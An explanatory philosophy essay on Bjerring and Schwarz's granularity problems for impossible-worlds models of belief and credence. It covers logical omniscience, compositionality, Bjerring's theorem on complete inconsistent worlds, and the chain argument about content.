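# Bjerring and Schwarz's granularity problems for impossible-worlds models of belief and credence

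## What are impossible worlds meant to solve?

Philosophers use the word *content* for what a sentence says or what a belief represents. "It is raining" and the French "il pleut" seem to have the same content, while "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday" clearly do not. A theory of content has to specify in general when contents are the same, and its granularity is how finely it distinguishes them. Almost every change of wording changes the content on a very fine-grained theory, while a very coarse-grained theory assigns the same content to sentences that seem to have little to do with each other. Philosophers call puzzles about how fine-grained a theory should be granularity problems.

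In "Granularity problems" (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2017), Jens Christian Bjerring and Wolfgang Schwarz examine a widely used theory that identifies contents with sets of possible worlds, and a popular repair that adds impossible worlds. They argue that the drawbacks of this repair are far greater than its supporters admit, and that no other theory gets the granularity right either. Both arguments start from the possible-worlds theory and its problems.

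### The possible-worlds model

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things might be. Bjerring and Schwarz start from everyday possibilities, such as the possibility that Bob is in Rome. The possibility that he is in Rome on a business trip is more specific, and a possible world is a possibility so specific that no more detail can be added. Under assumptions that Bjerring and Schwarz call plausible but not trivial, each everyday possibility corresponds to exactly one set of worlds, the ones that fill in its details in every available way. The possibility that Bob is in Rome can then be identified with the set of worlds at which Bob is in Rome.

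Write W for the set of all possible worlds and |A| for the set of worlds at which the sentence A is true. The model takes |A| to be the content of A. The other parts follow quickly:

- **Learning.** To learn that A is to rule out every world outside |A|. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap treated information this way in 1952, and Robert Stalnaker later applied the idea to conversation. When Bob tells Alice "I am in Rome", the worlds where he is in Paris drop out of the possibilities open between them.
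- **Belief.** Let L be the set of worlds that an agent has not ruled out, her live worlds. She believes that A when A is true at all of them, that is, when L lies wholly inside |A|. Jaakko Hintikka built his logic of knowledge and belief on this idea in 1962.
- **Credence.** A credence is a degree of belief, usually a number from 0 to 1. Spread a total probability of 1 over the worlds, and the agent's credence in A is the total probability of the worlds in |A|.

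Suppose Alice gives probability 0.5 to the worlds where Bob is in Rome, 0.1 to those where he is in Milan and 0.4 to those where he is in Paris. Her credence that he is in Italy is then 0.6. If she learns that he is in Italy, she rules out the Paris worlds and divides the probabilities of the rest by 0.6, which raises her credence that he is in Rome to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The model needs no separate rule that "Bob is in Italy" must be at least as probable as "Bob is in Rome", because every world where he is in Rome is also a world where he is in Italy.

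### Logical omniscience

The set inclusion that helps in Alice's case also causes the model's best-known defect. If A entails C, then C is true at every possible world where A is true, so |A| is a subset of |C|. If an agent believes A, all her live worlds are in |A| and therefore in |C|, so she also believes C. If C is a logical truth, |C| is the whole of W, so every agent believes C.

The same holds with many premises. If L lies inside the set for each premise, it lies inside their overlap, and the overlap lies inside the set for the conclusion. The length of the proof makes no difference. The agent therefore believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Similarly, for credences, logical truths get 1, no sentence gets a lower number than a sentence that entails it, and equivalent sentences get the same number.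 Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that this last requirement is reasonable for objective probability but wrong for an agent's own view, since she may not recognise that the two sentences are equivalent. The defect also matters in computer security, they note, where one wants to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number. The factors are the same at every possible world, so in this model no adversary could be in doubt about them.

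The problem extends from logic to mathematics, on the usual assumption that mathematical truths hold at all possible worlds. Bjerring and Schwarz open with "2+2=4" and "there are infinitely many primes". Both are true at every world in W, so both have W as their content, and the model treats them as the same claim. Yet a child can accept the first without having considered the second, and the second was once a discovery. Learning it should have ruled something out, but it excludes no world in W. The model also can't distinguish false mathematical claims from each other, since every necessary falsehood has the empty set as its content.

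Their other example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when they wrote. The conjecture is either true at every possible world or false at every one. So an agent with at least one live world believes either the conjecture or its negation, and her credence in the conjecture is exactly 1 or 0. The model cannot represent a mathematician who thinks the conjecture is very probably true but is not certain of it.

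Some philosophers have kept the model and tried to explain away the defect. Hintikka at first took his logic to describe an idealised sort of knowledge, on which a person who denies a consequence of what he knows is open to criticism once someone shows him the argument. But Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, objects that people may reject good arguments or be unable to follow them. Once the definition is tight enough to avoid such cases, it requires only that a proof exist, and it doesn't explain why a person's knowledge should extend to everything provable from what he knows.

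Stalnaker holds that a person who seems ignorant of a necessary truth is really ignorant of which content a sentence expresses. Francesco Berto and Daniel Nolan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), reply that someone wondering about Goldbach's conjecture understands "even", "sum" and "prime" as well as anyone does. David Lewis proposed that a mind can divide into logically perfect fragments that never come together. Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street ran east-west, that the nearby railroad ran north-south and that the two were roughly parallel, without ever putting the three beliefs together. Fragmentation fits this case well but fits Goldbach's conjecture badly, because the hard part there is seeing what follows from premises that a person can hold in mind all at once.

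A newer proposal keeps possible worlds and adds *topics*, which are what sentences are about. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) develop a system in which an agent can be ignorant of a logical truth because she does not grasp its topic. This fits their example of William III of England, who had no concept of nuclear war. But in their system an agent who grasps the topic of a logical truth is never ignorant of whether it holds, so the system cannot represent a student who understands a long theorem perfectly but has not found the proof.

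### Adding impossible worlds

By 1975 Hintikka had given up on idealisation. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted 1989), Hintikka concedes that logical omniscience seems to be a grave objection to the whole possible-worlds treatment of attitudes such as knowledge and belief. His diagnosis, as Jago sets it out, is that four assumptions cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows whatever is true at all the worlds that are possible as far as she can tell.
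2. People fail to know some logical consequences of what they know.
3. A sentence is logically true exactly when it is true at every possible world.
4. Every world that is possible as far as an agent can tell is logically possible.

Hintikka kept the second, which is plainly true, and dropped the fourth. People who cannot work out every consequence of what they know must consider options that "only look possible" but contain a hidden contradiction. These options are impossible worlds, where some logical, mathematical or other necessary falsehood is true. Veikko Rantala gave them a general formal treatment in 1982, and Daniel Nolan, Graham Priest and Mark Jago, among others, later defended them. Nolan's principle is that for every impossibility there is an impossible world that represents it. Priest goes further and requires, for any two different sentences, a world where the first is true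 and the second is not.

Bjerring and Schwarz meet both demands with a deliberately simple construction. A world is any set of English sentences, and a sentence is true at a world exactly when it is a member of the set. They admit that ambiguity and context-dependence cause problems for this construction, and they offer it only as an illustration. Some of these sets describe possible worlds, but most do not. One set contains "2+2=4" but lacks "there are infinitely many primes", so the two sentences no longer have the same content. Another contains Goldbach's conjecture, and a third contains its negation. An agent can have both of these among her live worlds, in which case she believes neither sentence. Her credence in the conjecture can take any value, depending on how much probability she gives to the worlds that contain it.

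The proposal adds impossible worlds but keeps the definitions of content, learning, belief and credence. Ordinary logic doesn't have to change either. Logicians who use impossible worlds commonly define logical truth and consequence by the possible worlds alone, and use the impossible ones only to model what somebody knows or believes. The derivation of omniscience now fails at its first step, because A may entail C even though some worlds that contain A do not contain C. Bjerring and Schwarz grant that the proposal is more than a technical fix, because it captures the thought that for ordinary people the space of possibilities is larger than logic allows.

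A more cautious plan than allowing any set of sentences is to allow only worlds at which some weaker logic still holds. Hector Levesque did this in 1984, with worlds at which a sentence and its negation can both be true, or neither, while "and" and "or" behave normally. An agent can then hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. But the old derivation still works with the new logic in place of the old. If A entails C in the weaker logic, every admissible world that makes A true makes C true, so whoever believes A believes C. Even with a very weak logic, a world that obeys a rule at one step obeys it at the next, so the agent believes the thousandth consequence as well as the first. Berto and Jago, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), call the result a weakened form of logical omniscience and think it wrong for finite agents.

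Hintikka's impossible worlds, which he took from Rantala, have the same problem. In these worlds, "every" and "some" work like draws from an urn whose stock of individuals may change between draws. If the first change comes late enough, a person who considers only sentences with few nested quantifiers will not notice anything wrong. An agent can therefore fail to know complicated logical truths involving "every" and "some". But a sentence built only from "and", "or" and "not" involves no draws, so, as Jago shows, each agent still knows every truth of propositional logic, however long.

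Bjerring and Schwarz argue that to model what ordinary people find possible, one needs worlds where A is true and B false even when A entails B in some non-classical logic. They therefore set aside worlds that obey a logic weaker than classical logic, known in the literature as "Australian" worlds, and discuss "American" worlds, which are not bound by any logic.

With lawless worlds, it is easy to model an agent who believes exactly the sentences on some list, however foolish, because the list itself can serve as her only live world. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), Bjerring observes that this works for extremely non-ideal agents, who cannot perform even the most elementary deductions. Most people, however, are competent but limited reasoners, who make the simple inferences and miss some of the long ones. Modelling them is much harder, and Bjerring proves that this cannot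 be done with worlds that settle every question.

### The two claims of *Granularity problems*

A distinction is *hyperintensional* when it separates sentences that are true at exactly the same possible worlds, such as "2+2=4" and "there are infinitely many primes". Jago has written that impossible worlds bring such distinctions into the possible-worlds framework "while preserving its best features". Bjerring and Schwarz's first claim is that they do not. They say that one can formally identify fine-grained contents with sets of possible and impossible worlds, but that these sets can no longer serve the purposes that sets of possible worlds served in semantics and in models of knowledge, information and communication. They call the result a completely different theory that looks like a moderate extension of the old one, though they don't say it must be false.

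The second claim applies to any notion of content, not only those that use worlds. Both everyday judgement and philosophical theory seem to call for contents that are finer-grained than sets of possible worlds but coarser-grained than sentences. Bjerring and Schwarz argue that no such intermediate notion can fit those judgements, roughly because small steps that each seem to preserve content can add up to a large step that does not. They conclude that any notion of content must be implausibly coarse-grained, implausibly fine-grained, or both.

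Bjerring and Schwarz focus throughout on content and on the beliefs, knowledge and assertions that have it. They use the word "credence" once, in a passing remark about an agent who suspects that a sentence and its negation might both be false. Others have worked on degrees of belief. Halpern and Pucella studied probabilities over impossible worlds, and Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2021 to define credences over worlds that a limited thinker has not yet ruled out.

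## What is lost when impossible worlds are added?

Speakers can understand sentences they have never met before, because they know the words and how to combine them. Semanticists therefore look for rules that determine the content of a complex sentence from the contents of its parts, and they call a theory with such rules *compositional*. In the possible-worlds model the rules can be very short:

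- "A and B" is true at a world exactly when A and B are both true there.
- "It is not the case that A" is true at a world exactly when A is not true there.
- "It is necessary that A" is true at a world exactly when A is true at all worlds.

In the possible-worlds model, the content of "A and B" is the overlap of the contents of A and B, and the content of "not A" is the set of worlds outside the content of A. Similar rules cover "ought" and "if A were the case, B would be the case". Bjerring and Schwarz consider these rules a major reason for the model's popularity in semantics, and argue that all of them fail once contents include impossible worlds.

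Let R be "it rains", and take the sentence "not (not-R and not (R and not-R))". We can work out its content from the inside out using the rules for "and" and "not". No world is both in the set for R and outside it, so the content of "R and not-R" is the empty set, and the content of its negation is the set of all worlds. The overlap of that set with the not-R worlds is just the not-R worlds, and the outermost "not" turns these into the R worlds. So the long sentence has the same content as "it rains", although a person could easily accept one and be puzzled by the other. The calculation doesn't depend on the worlds being possible, so the two sentences still have the same content however many impossible worlds one adds, as long as "and" and "not" obey their rules there.

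The rule for "necessarily" fails on either reading of "all worlds". If it means all possible worlds, then "it is necessary that 2+2=4" and "it is necessary that there are infinitely many primes" are again true at the same worlds, which a fine-grained theory is meant to avoid. If it means all worlds whatsoever, then it is not necessary that 2+2=4, because some impossible world lacks that sentence.

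A supporter of impossible worlds can keep the old rules for possible worlds, but the content of a sentence now includes impossible worlds too, and the old rules don't determine which ones. David Ripley, who defends impossible worlds, suggests that "and" expresses some function from two sets of worlds to a third, but he doesn't specify the function. If worlds are sets of English sentences, we can say that the function takes the worlds that contain A and the worlds that contain B to the worlds that contain "A and B". Bjerring and Schwarz object that this rule is uninformative. An equally correct rule for "or" takes the same two sets to the worlds that contain "A or B", so someone who didn't know which of the two words meant conjunction couldn't find out from the rules.

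Supporters of impossible worlds generally agree that they must abandon the classical rules, but they disagree with Bjerring and Schwarz about how much this matters. Bjerring and Schwarz think it means giving up seventy years of work in semantics with little hope of finding equally powerful rules.

### Sentences in disguise

Schwarz had raised a broader objection on his blog six years before the joint paper, in *Coarse-grained meanings and impossible worlds* (2011). He begins with a theory without contents, which treats a belief as a disposition to utter or accept certain sentences. This theory can explain how such dispositions pass from one speaker to another, but not why it matters whether somebody says "it is raining" or "it isn't raining". Sets of possible worlds connect these sentences with the weather, and so explain why hearing "it is raining" can make a person fetch an umbrella.

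If we use sets of sentences as worlds, contents become fine enough to separate any two sentences. The content of "il pleut" is then the set of all sets of sentences that contain "il pleut". Someone who knows a little set theory but no French can work this out and still have no idea whether to pack an umbrella or sunscreen. Schwarz concludes that these contents are just the sentences themselves "decorated with set-theoretic distractions".

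A reader of the blog pointed out that the same objection applies to *possible* worlds if they are built from English sentences. Schwarz agreed, but said he thinks of worlds as maximally specific properties or states of affairs. So his complaint about losing the connection to the weather is about what the worlds consist of, and a supporter of impossible worlds can try to meet it by building them from something other than sentences.

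In *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?*, Jago addresses the "full circle" objection, which he had heard in discussion but had not seen in print. He builds worlds from the sentences of a *Lagadonian* language, in which every object is its own name and every property is its own predicate. In this language, the sentence saying that Bertie the dog is adorable contains Bertie himself and the property of being adorable. The content of an English sentence about Bertie therefore involves the dog and not just his name.

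This meets the umbrella objection, since a person who knew that the content of "il pleut" involved rain itself would know to pack an umbrella. But the link to the weather comes from what the Lagadonian sentences are made of, so the link would be just as good if the content of "il pleut" were a single Lagadonian sentence, without any worlds. Jago later came close to accepting this in "Hyperintensional Propositions" (2015), where he compares his sentences with Russellian propositions, which are ordered sequences of objects and properties, and finds no theoretically important difference. As semantic theorists, he writes, "we can move freely between the two conceptions".

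Jago also defends the extreme fineness of his contents. Suppose a person's knowledge were always closed under the standard rules for one logical word, such as "and", meaning that they knew whatever followed by those rules from what they knew. Only the meaning of "and" and the nature of knowledge could explain this. But the rules for "not" and "if" are related to the meanings of those words in the same way, so knowledge would have to be closed under them too. Together, the rules yield every logical consequence, and nobody knows all the consequences of what they know. Jago infers that knowledge is not automatically closed under the rules for any logical word, and that the theory therefore needs a world for every set of sentences.

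### A compositional construction

Jago and Francesco Berto worked out the Lagadonian approach in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019), where they try to show that it is compositional after all. Lenta (2025), in *Worldly Hyperintensionality*, sets out their method and criticises it. Write A* for the Lagadonian translation of A. The content of A is the set of all worlds that contain A*. To get from the contents of A and B to the content of "A and B", one proceeds as follows:

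1. Find the sentence that all the worlds in the content of A have in common. One of these worlds contains A* and nothing else, so the common sentence must be A*.
2. Find B* from the content of B in the same way.
3. Join A* and B* with the Lagadonian symbol for "and".
4. Add the new sentence to every world. The results are exactly the worlds that contain it, and they make up the content of "A and B".

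This makes the content of the whole a function of the contents of its parts, so impossible worlds are compatible with compositionality in the strict sense. But it does not answer Bjerring and Schwarz's complaint, because the four steps work the same way for any two-place connective. Lenta suggests that the "and" of a Lagadonian language would most naturally be the truth function for conjunction, which differs from the truth function for "or". However, a world can contain the conjunction of A* and B* without containing either, so the truth function does not affect which worlds go into the content.

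Lenta's own objection is that the method forces a choice between compositionality and the right granularity. Order must matter in Lagadonian sentences, or "5<7" and "7<5" would have the same translation. But then "it is rainy and windy" and "it is windy and rainy" have different translations and so different contents, although any competent speaker would take them to mean the same. Berto and Jago accept that such pairs mean the same, and for this notion of content they keep only the worlds where certain equivalences hold, including the one between "A and B" and "B and A".

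Lenta shows how this restriction affects the method, using a language of four sentences: p, q, "p and q" and "q and p". Of the sixteen sets of these sentences, eight contain both conjunctions or neither. With only these eight as worlds, "p and q" and "q and p" have the same content, as they should. But all the worlds in that content have two sentences in common instead of one, so the first step no longer picks out a single translation. The last step also fails, because adding "p and q" to the world that contains only p gives a set with one conjunction but not the other, which the restriction excludes.

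Lenta admits that this does not rule out every kind of compositionality, and in his example a small change restores it. Instead of adding "p and q" to all eight worlds, one can select the worlds that already contain it. These four worlds are exactly the content of "p and q". So the objection defeats Berto and Jago's method as they state it, but it doesn't show that a theory of impossible worlds with sensible granularity can't be compositional. However, the repaired rule is as uninformative as the toy rule for "and", since it also just selects the worlds that contain the conjunction.

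### Bjerring's theorem

A supporter of impossible worlds might give up on informative rules of meaning and still want to use the worlds to model belief. But it is difficult to model reasoners who are competent but limited. David Lewis described this problem in a letter to Graham Priest. He found he could reason about subtly impossible situations and reject suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but he did not understand the distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities.

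Bjerring makes the distinction precise for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Here ¬A means "not A" and A→B means "if A then B". A set of sentences is *blatantly* inconsistent if deriving a contradiction (a sentence and its negation) from it takes at most one step. Any other inconsistent set is *subtly* inconsistent. For example, {A, A→B, ¬B} is blatantly inconsistent because one use of modus ponens derives B from A and A→B, and B contradicts ¬B. A competent but limited reasoner should be able to exclude every world with a blatant inconsistency while leaving open some worlds whose inconsistencies are all subtle.

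One of Bjerring's examples of a subtle inconsistency is the set {A, B, A→(B→C), ¬C}. Deriving the contradiction takes two steps, first inferring B→C from A and A→(B→C), and then C from B and B→C. But any complete world that contains these four sentences is blatantly inconsistent. A complete world contains each sentence or its negation, so it must also contain B→C or ¬(B→C). If it contains B→C, then B, B→C and ¬C are blatantly inconsistent. If it contains ¬(B→C), this contradicts B→C, which follows from A and A→(B→C) in one step.

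Bjerring proves that the same happens with every inconsistency. No space of complete worlds contains impossible worlds without containing blatantly impossible ones. His proof uses a standard fact about any set of sentences that meets two conditions:

- For every A, the set contains exactly one of A and ¬A.
- For every A and B, the set contains A→B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

Such a set is always consistent. To see why, count a simple sentence as true if it is in the set and false if it is not. The two conditions match the truth tables for "not" and "if", so every longer sentence in the set comes out true as well. ("And" and "or" need no conditions of their own, because one can define them from "not" and "if".)

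An inconsistent complete world must therefore violate one of the conditions. If it violates the first, it contains both A and ¬A for some A, since a complete world cannot lack both. If it violates the second, it may contain A→B and A but lack B. Then it contains ¬B, and modus ponens gives a contradiction. Otherwise, it lacks A→B although it also lacks A or contains B, so it contains ¬(A→B) together with either ¬A or B. Since "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, one step from ¬(A→B) gives both A and ¬B, one of which contradicts what the world contains. Every inconsistent complete world is therefore blatantly inconsistent.

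Bjerring treats the step from ¬(A→B) to A and ¬B as a single inference, but in some systems of logic it takes more than one. Changing "one step" to "a few steps" would make little difference to the problem.

Bjerring and Schwarz give another version of the argument, which makes it clearer why the length of a proof doesn't matter. Suppose a complete world contains a complicated contradiction K. There is a proof of ¬K in which each line is either a simple logical truth or follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. Because the world is complete, it contains each line or its negation. If it contains the negation of some line, take the first such line. The world then contains either the negation of a simple logical truth or the premises of a simple inference together with the negation of its conclusion. If there is no such line, the world contains the whole proof, including its last line ¬K,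 as well as K. So the world contains a simple inconsistency however long the proof is.

A limited reasoner can take this step even though a complete world contains infinitely many sentences, because she does not have to inspect worlds one at a time. She is certain that A, A→B and ¬B are never true together, whatever A and B are. This is enough to exclude every world where three such sentences are all true, whether or not she could find them.

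So if a model uses complete worlds, an agent whose live worlds include no blatantly impossible ones is logically omniscient again, because all of her live worlds are logically possible. If they do include some, the agent is not competent, because she leaves open situations that a beginner in logic could rule out.

### Vague knowledge and incomplete worlds

Jago has offered two solutions. The first concerns a similar puzzle about knowledge. People do not know all the consequences of what they know, so a long proof from something they know to something they don't must contain a small step whose premises they know but whose conclusion they don't. Yet it seems wrong to say that a reasonably rational person knows the premises of some trivial inference but not its conclusion. Jago answers that it is vague how far her knowledge extends. It ends somewhere along the proof, but there is no step at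 which it definitely ends, just as no grain is definitely the one whose removal turns a heap of sand into something less than a heap.

Bjerring and Schwarz think that appealing to vagueness helps with the puzzle about knowledge but not with the theorem. If an agent definitely excludes all blatantly impossible worlds, then by the theorem the agent definitely excludes every other impossible complete world too. Vagueness is useful where a series runs gradually from clear cases on one side to clear cases on the other. Inconsistent sets form such a series, from those that take one step to refute to those that take thousands, but inconsistent complete worlds do not, because any of them can be refuted in one step.

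Jago's second proposal is to allow incomplete worlds. The set {A, B, A→(B→C), ¬C} can then be a world without containing either B→C or its negation, and its inconsistency stays subtle. The theorem does not apply to such worlds, as Bjerring noted in 2013. He suggested that people who already favor incomplete worlds could use his result as a further argument for them.

Bjerring and Schwarz (2017) reply that an incomplete world is not a maximally specific way things might be. If an agent thinks that S and ¬S might both fail to be true, a world with neither may well be live for her. But most people who fail to see the consequences of their beliefs have no such doubts. An agent may be certain, for each line of the proof of ¬K, that either the line or its negation is true. Bjerring and Schwarz argue that no world with a gap at one of these lines can then be live for her. Yet K may still seem possible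 to her, and she could learn something by being told that ¬K. Since the worlds with gaps were never live for her, learning ¬K cannot consist in excluding them, and the original problem returns.

Bjerring and Schwarz state their conclusion only for those who want worlds to be maximally specific ways things might be, and Jago does not want this. He counts any set of Lagadonian sentences as a world, so a world can contain "S or ¬S" without containing either S or ¬S. Like Hintikka, he holds that an agent believes "S or ¬S" when all her live worlds contain that sentence, even if some or all of them contain neither S nor ¬S. He can therefore represent the agent in the 2017 example without making her doubt that S or its negation is true, so the reply does not refute his model.

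But it does show what his model gives up. Sets of possible worlds could represent possibilities because each world filled in every detail and excluded every other world. Incomplete worlds do not exclude each other. If one world contains only A and another contains A and B, the second just adds to the first, so an agent with both among her live worlds is not choosing between two ways things might be.

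Incomplete worlds also leave open how many gaps a competent reasoner should tolerate. Bjerring considers a world that contains "A and B" but neither A nor B, and doubts that it is a genuine possibility for anyone who understands "and". If it isn't, a world should presumably contain whatever follows from it in one simple step. But then the world containing the four sentences of his example must also contain B→C, which makes them blatantly inconsistent. Without this requirement, the agent may fail to believe even the simplest consequences of her beliefs. But applying it repeatedly eventually adds every consequence. This is a reason to look at models that count an agent's steps of reasoning instead of relying on the worlds alone.

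### Learning as adding to a list

Bjerring and Schwarz's most general objection is that sets of impossible worlds, unlike sets of possible worlds, do not represent anything by being sets. Everyday possibilities correspond to sets of possible worlds only if the ordering of those possibilities from less to more specific meets certain conditions, such as that no two different possibilities are each at least as specific as the other.

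With impossible worlds, it is no longer clear what "more specific" means. If the more specific possibility is the one that logically entails the other, the condition fails, because a fine-grained theory distinguishes many possibilities that entail each other. If the entailment must instead be *obvious*, A may be more specific than B, and B more specific than C, without A being more specific than C, since two obvious entailments can combine into one that is not obvious.

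The construction from sets of sentences hides this problem, because it still assigns a set of worlds to every sentence. But the sets for different sentences are never subsets of each other. For any two different sentences A and B, some world contains A but not B, such as the world that contains only A. So the worlds where Bob is in Rome are not a subset of the worlds where he is in Italy. Other sets do include all the worlds for a given sentence, but it is hard to see what they represent. Bjerring and Schwarz ask about the set that contains every world with "2+2=4" and a few worlds with "2+2=5". In the possible-worlds model, anyone who believes something also believes whatever corresponds to a set that includes all the same worlds and more. If that held here, someone who believes that 2+2=4 would also believe whatever Bjerring and Schwarz's set represents, but it is unclear what that is.

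Adding impossible worlds also affects how learning is modelled. Formally, an agent who learns A still excludes the worlds that lack A. But Bjerring and Schwarz argue that the only significant fact about the worlds she has not excluded is which sentences they all contain, since these are the sentences she believes. Learning A adds one sentence to this list, so excluding worlds is just "a roundabout way of representing the addition of a new sentence".

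Berto and Jago consider a related objection to their own account of sameness of meaning. The objection is that the equivalences they impose on contents seem to account for all of the theory's results, and formally the contents "could be sets of root vegetables". Lenta reports that they answer by citing other advantages of their theory over a rival that gets the equivalences without imposing them. The rival identifies a sentence's content with the set of things that would make it true. Lenta thinks the objection holds whatever the rivals are like. If the basic worlds need such heavy revision to give the right contents, he sees little point in starting from them.

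The list grows by exactly one sentence if an agent's live worlds are *all* the worlds that contain what she already believes, but not in general, because a modeller can choose fewer live worlds. Suppose that all of Alice's live worlds that contain "Bob is in Rome" also contain "Bob is in Italy", while some live worlds contain neither. At first she believes neither sentence. When she learns that Bob is in Rome, she excludes the worlds that lack this sentence. All the remaining worlds contain "Bob is in Italy", so she gains two beliefs from one piece of news.

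However, the link between Rome and Italy holds only because the modeller chose live worlds for Alice that include it. With possible worlds, the link comes from the contents themselves and holds for every agent. A modeller who uses impossible worlds has to decide separately for each agent which consequences hold in that agent's live worlds, and the contents of the sentences don't help with that decision.

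## Can any notion of content avoid being too coarse or too fine?

If worlds are arbitrary sets of English sentences, no two sentences have the same content. Bjerring and Schwarz give five arguments that this is as bad as giving every mathematical truth the same content.

Some pairs of sentences plainly make the same claim, such as "I nearly fell" and "I almost fell", or "3 < 9" and "9 > 3".

The same goes for discoveries and other attitudes. Euclid discovered that there are infinitely many primes, and he did not make a second discovery when he found that the number of primes is infinite. No one can notice that Bob nearly fell without noticing that he almost fell. If these were different contents, we would have to explain why the two acts of noticing always occur together. It is simpler to say that there is one act, which can be described in two ways.

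Translation is another problem. The Russian for "it is raining" literally means "goes rain". If no two English sentences can have the same content, an English sentence can hardly have the same content as a Russian one that differs in grammar as well as words. "Euclid believed that there are infinitely many primes" would then credit Euclid with a belief that only English can express, although nobody in his time spoke English.

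Very fine contents also make it hard to explain how mental states get their contents. Presumably a belief has its content because of what causes it, how it affects behaviour and how it connects with other beliefs. These facts seem unable to distinguish the belief that Bob nearly fell from the belief that he almost fell. Stalnaker argued in 1976 that such facts yield nothing finer than sets of possible worlds. If sentences get their contents from speakers' thoughts, as Paul Grice and his followers hold, the contents of sentences will be equally coarse.

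Finally, some philosophical projects need different sentences to have the same content. Gottlob Frege's *Grundlagen* (1884) relies on the idea that "A and B are parallel" has the same content as "A and B have the same direction". Frege may have been wrong about this, but not merely because the two sentences use different words.

A supporter of very fine contents could reply that people who speak of "the same discovery" only mean discoveries with very similar contents. Hornischer (2017), in *Hyperintensionality and Synonymy*, traces this kind of view to Nelson Goodman and Benson Mates, who held that different sentences never mean exactly the same thing and that synonyms are only very similar in meaning. But on this view the similarity between sentences explains our judgements of sameness, so it is unclear why each sentence needs a content of its own.

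### Equipollence

Frege also held that two sentences have the same content exactly when they are *equipollent*, meaning that nobody could regard one as true and the other as false. By this test, "3 < 9" and "9 > 3" have the same content, but "2+2=4" and "there are infinitely many primes" do not.

Whether two sentences are equipollent depends on whom "nobody" covers. An algebra student may wonder whether "x = ln y" and "y = eˣ" could differ in truth value, while her teacher finds it obvious that they can't. Bjerring and Schwarz therefore treat equipollence as a scale. For ideal reasoners who see every consequence at once, equipollence comes close to truth at the same possible worlds. For utterly confused reasoners, no two sentences are equipollent, so contents are as fine-grained as the sentences themselves.

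Bjerring and Schwarz welcome this flexibility because they doubt that one grain suits every purpose. A formal proof establishes much finer-grained content than a map represents. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" name the same animal. We usually treat the two words as interchangeable when we report the beliefs of someone who speaks no English, but in other contexts we don't.

Equipollence has other problems as a test of content. Hornischer points out that "apples are apples" and "bananas are bananas" count as equipollent, because nobody could doubt either, although they seem to differ in content. But Bjerring and Schwarz's main objection applies to any test that gives content an intermediate grain.

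### The chain argument

Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensional semantics*, compare "(5² × 211 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7" with "7 = 7". Both are true at every possible world, but most people have to do some work to see that the first is true. The work can consist entirely of small steps:

1. (5² × 211 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7
2. (25 × 211 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7
3. (25 × 200 + 25 × 11 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7
4. (5000 + 25 × 11 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7
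5. (5000 + 275 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7
6. (5275 − 4) ÷ 753 = 7
7. 5271 ÷ 753 = 7
8. (4900 + 371) ÷ 753 = 7
9. (7 × 700 + 371) ÷ 753 = 7
10. (7 × 700 + 7 × 53) ÷ 753 = 7
11. (7 × 753) ÷ 753 = 7
12. 7 = 7

Bjerring and Schwarz argue that three plausible claims about such a chain cannot all be true:

- **Neighbours agree.** Each line has the same content as the next, because anyone with basic arithmetic can see at once that they are equivalent.
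- **The ends differ.** Line 1 and line 12 have different contents, because the same person can wonder whether line 1 is true but not whether line 12 is.
- **Sameness is identity.** Two sentences have the same content when the content of one *is* the content of the other.

Identity is transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. So if each line has the same content as the next, line 1 has the same content as line 3, then as line 4, and eventually as line 12, but lines 1 and 12 were supposed to differ in content.

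The argument assumes only that each sentence has a content, which could be a set of worlds, a structured object, a mental state or something else. It does not depend on Frege's test. Any assignment of contents divides the chain into blocks of lines that share a content. Suppose the only division is between lines 6 and 7. Then lines 1 and 6 have the same content and lines 6 and 7 have different contents, although it is much easier to see that 5275 − 4 is 5271 than to get from line 1 to line 6.

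Chains also occur outside mathematics. German has only one word for woodchucks, "Waldmurmeltier", so "there are woodchucks" and "there are whistle-pigs" both translate as "es gibt Waldmurmeltiere". If translation preserves content, the two English sentences have the same content even in contexts where we want to distinguish them. Hornischer cites an online thesaurus that lists 2,259 synonyms for "strong". We can apply these adjectives to the same noun and order the resulting sentences so that neighbours seem to mean the same, but the first and last clearly do not.

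### Vague contents and structured contents

Bjerring and Schwarz argue that it doesn't help to say it is vague where the content changes, as Jago says it is vague where a person's knowledge ends. They reply that some pairs of sentences *definitely* have the same content, and that this relation is transitive too. So if each sentence in a chain definitely has the same content as the next, the first and last definitely have the same content as well.

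Jago's account of vague contents avoids the contradiction by claiming only that trivially equivalent sentences never definitely differ in content. They need not definitely have the same content. Bjerring and Skipper object that this is too weak, because "x = y" and "y = x" definitely have the same content.

Bjerring and Schwarz seem right about that pair, but the chain argument needs every step to be as safe as the step from "x = y" to "y = x". Each step in the chain above involves a small calculation, and one could insist that a person who works out that 25 × 11 is 275 has learned something. A better chain might start from a sentence with hundreds of clauses joined by "and" and "or", and swap two clauses or change the grouping at each step. Each change seems as safe as reversing "x = y", but after enough of them few people would recognise the sentence.

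Other theories divide the chain by a strict rule. Neo-Russellians say that contents differ whenever the sentences differ in grammatical structure or in what their words refer to. On this view, the twelve lines above all have different contents, because any two differ in structure or in the numbers they refer to. So do "3 < 9" and "9 > 3", and the English "it is raining" and its Russian translation. But "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" have the same content, because both names refer to Venus. Yet people had to discover that the evening star, Hesperus, is the morning star, Phosphorus.

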